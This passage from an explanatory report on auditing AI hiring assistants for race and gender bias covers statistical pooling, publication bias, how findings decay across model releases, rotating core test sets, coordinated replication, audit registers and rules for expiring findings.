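If the true gaps were the same, a value of 8 or more would occur only about 2% of the time. The analyst should therefore allow for real differences between the audits. The variance of the three results is 9, of which sampling error accounts for 1.5², or 2.25. That leaves 6.75 for real differences, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The standard error of the average becomes

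SE = √((2.25 + 6.75) ÷ 3) = 1.7.

This nearly doubles the uncertainty. Three audits are too few to estimate the real differences well, and an interval that also accounts for this runs from about −6.5 to 8.5.

The disagreement between the audits is more informative than their average result. If they used the same test on three products, one product probably favours White applicants and another may favour Black applicants. An employer will use only one of these products, so a rejected applicant gains nothing from an opposite bias in another. If the audits tested the same product in different ways, the result depends on the method, and one test is not enough to certify the product.

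An average across products can still describe what applicants face overall, but only if it weights each product by how much employers use it. If the first assistant screens 90% of applications and the others 5% each, the weighted average is about 3.6 points, not 1.0.

Pooling also can't recover results that nobody published. Suppose 100 teams each audit a perfectly fair assistant with a standard error of 1.5 points. About five will find a statistically significant gap by chance, of at least 2.9 points each. If only those five teams publish, every published result will be a false alarm. Companies have the opposite incentive, to publish the audits they pass, so missing results could distort the record in either direction.

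### How long a finding lasts

The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term temporal validity for how far a finding still holds at a later time. Munger has argued that research on social media loses value quickly because the platforms and their users keep changing, as the repeated audits of TikTok also suggest. The problem may be worse for language models. Geiger and colleagues sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, asking for salary advice and varying the new employee's gender, university and subject. Many of the biases they found were not consistent across versions, and switching version changed the recommended salary more than switching gender did.

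Suppose an audit measures a gap with a standard error of 0.5 points, and each new release typically moves the true gap by one point, up or down at random. After four releases, using the old figure to estimate the current gap gives a typical error of √(0.5² + 4 × 1²), or 2.1 points. Making the original audit four times as large would reduce that error only to 2.0 points, so the money would be better spent on testing the new release.

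Nobody knows the typical change per release for any commercial hiring tool, because nobody has published a long enough series of identical tests. The closest evidence is Gao and colleagues' comparison of three OpenAI models from 2023, 2024 and 2026. The gap was 2.12 points in favour of White names in the 2023 model, 0.61 in favour of Black names in the 2024 model, and nearly zero in the 2026 model. An employer who relied on the 2023 result in 2026 would have been worrying about a gap that had almost disappeared in the newest model.

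So a percentage measured on one version of a system soon becomes outdated, but researchers can still accumulate knowledge about why the gaps arise, how fast they change and which tests detect them.

### Mechanisms and model families

Studying causes is the most ambitious way to produce findings that outlast a model release. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suggest, without direct evidence, that models favour women and minorities because developers adjust them after the main training to correct the opposite bias. A team could test this explanation by comparing open-weight models before and after that adjustment. If it held up across several developers, auditors would know to test again whenever a company changed that stage of training.

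Karvonen and Marks identified patterns in the activations of open-weight models that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models assessed résumés. The gaps between groups usually fell below one percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. They had found the patterns using artificial examples, but the method still worked on real résumés, which is some evidence that the finding generalises. Auditors would need the company's help to repeat this on a closed model.

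A model's family is a less reliable guide to its behaviour. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had almost none.

### Repeating a fixed core of tests

Running the same core tests on every release would show how fast behaviour changes. For the hiring assistant, the core might consist of 500 applications, 40 names of each kind and one scoring rule. Each new audit would run the core tests first, then add others suited to the new version.

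If the core becomes a training target, models may improve on it without becoming fairer elsewhere. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that recent models showed less gender and racial bias but still had significant bias related to educational background. Developers may have concentrated on what auditors usually test, although the study can't show why the difference arose. A core limited to race and gender would also miss discrimination by age and disability, which has been found among human employers.

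Since the items are secret only until an auditor first sends them, it is better to replace part of the core at each release. The first audit uses sets A and B, the second B and C, and the third C and D. Set B then links the first two audits, and the auditor can publish it afterwards. However, errors build up along the chain. If each link has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, a comparison of the first release with the fifth spans four links and has a standard error of 1.5 × √4, or 3 points. Keeping a few items for every release could reveal training on the test, as the published phishing requests did.

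### Several teams and one register

Coordinated replication means that several teams agree on a protocol and run it separately. It works best if they also exchange methods. Suppose one auditor finds a gap of +4 on assistant X and another finds −2 on assistant Y. Each then tests the other's assistant. Apart from chance, the four results should follow one of these patterns if a single cause explains the disagreement:

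| Source of the disagreement | First method on X | First method on Y | Second method on X | Second method on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistants differ | +4 | −2 | +4 | −2 |
| The methods differ | +4 | +4 | −2 | −2 |

Two extra tests would reveal more than ten more audits that each used a new method on a new product. The results might also fall between these patterns, which would mean that both causes contribute. Vohra and Ravikiran did part of this when they reused the materials from the charitable aid study. Their results pointed in the same direction as the originals but were too imprecise to count as a successful replication.

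When all audit teams use the same protocol, any flaw in it can affect all their results. Each team should therefore run the common tests and at least one of its own design. If the common tests find nothing while several different tests designed by the teams find the same gap, the protocol is probably flawed.

Registering every audit before it starts would deal with the missing results. Each entry would need only the question, the product, the main measure, the expected completion date and, once the audit ends, the result or the reason there isn't one. A confidential audit could keep its details sealed but would still be counted. If a register listed 40 audits of hiring tools and only 12 had reported, readers would know that 28 results were missing, and a meta-analyst could ask those teams for them. A voluntary register would probably attract the most careful auditors and miss the rest, and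 the empty preregistration field in *Evaluation Cards* suggests that evaluators won't fill in such a register merely because it exists. Employers and regulators would therefore have to refuse unregistered audits.

### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues go beyond stating in the report when a finding expires. Under their proposal, it would lose its current status automatically when one of its conditions failed. They want auditors to examine slow-moving matters such as a company's governance at intervals, review major changes and serious incidents when they happen, and monitor fast-changing behaviour all the time. For the hiring assistant, that might look like this:

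| Finding | When it lapses | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between names is under three points | A new model version or new instructions from the company, or an alarm from a drift test | Runs the core tests within days |
| The result applies to entry-level office jobs | The company sells the assistant for other kinds of job | Tests applications for those jobs |
| The company tests for bias before every release | A change of policy, a serious incident, or a year without a check | Inspects release records and interviews staff |

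An audit report can expire automatically only if somebody learns that the system has changed. The company's contractual duty to report changes should therefore continue after the audit, with drift tests as a check. The public record should show the expiry the same day, because an employer who downloaded the report last year won't otherwise know that it has lapsed.

Favourable and adverse findings should expire differently. A favourable finding should lapse when its conditions no longer hold, and the company should then stop advertising it. An adverse finding should stay on the record, marked with the version it describes, until somebody has tested the new version and found the fault gone. If adverse findings disappeared with every new version, a company could escape them by making a trivial update.
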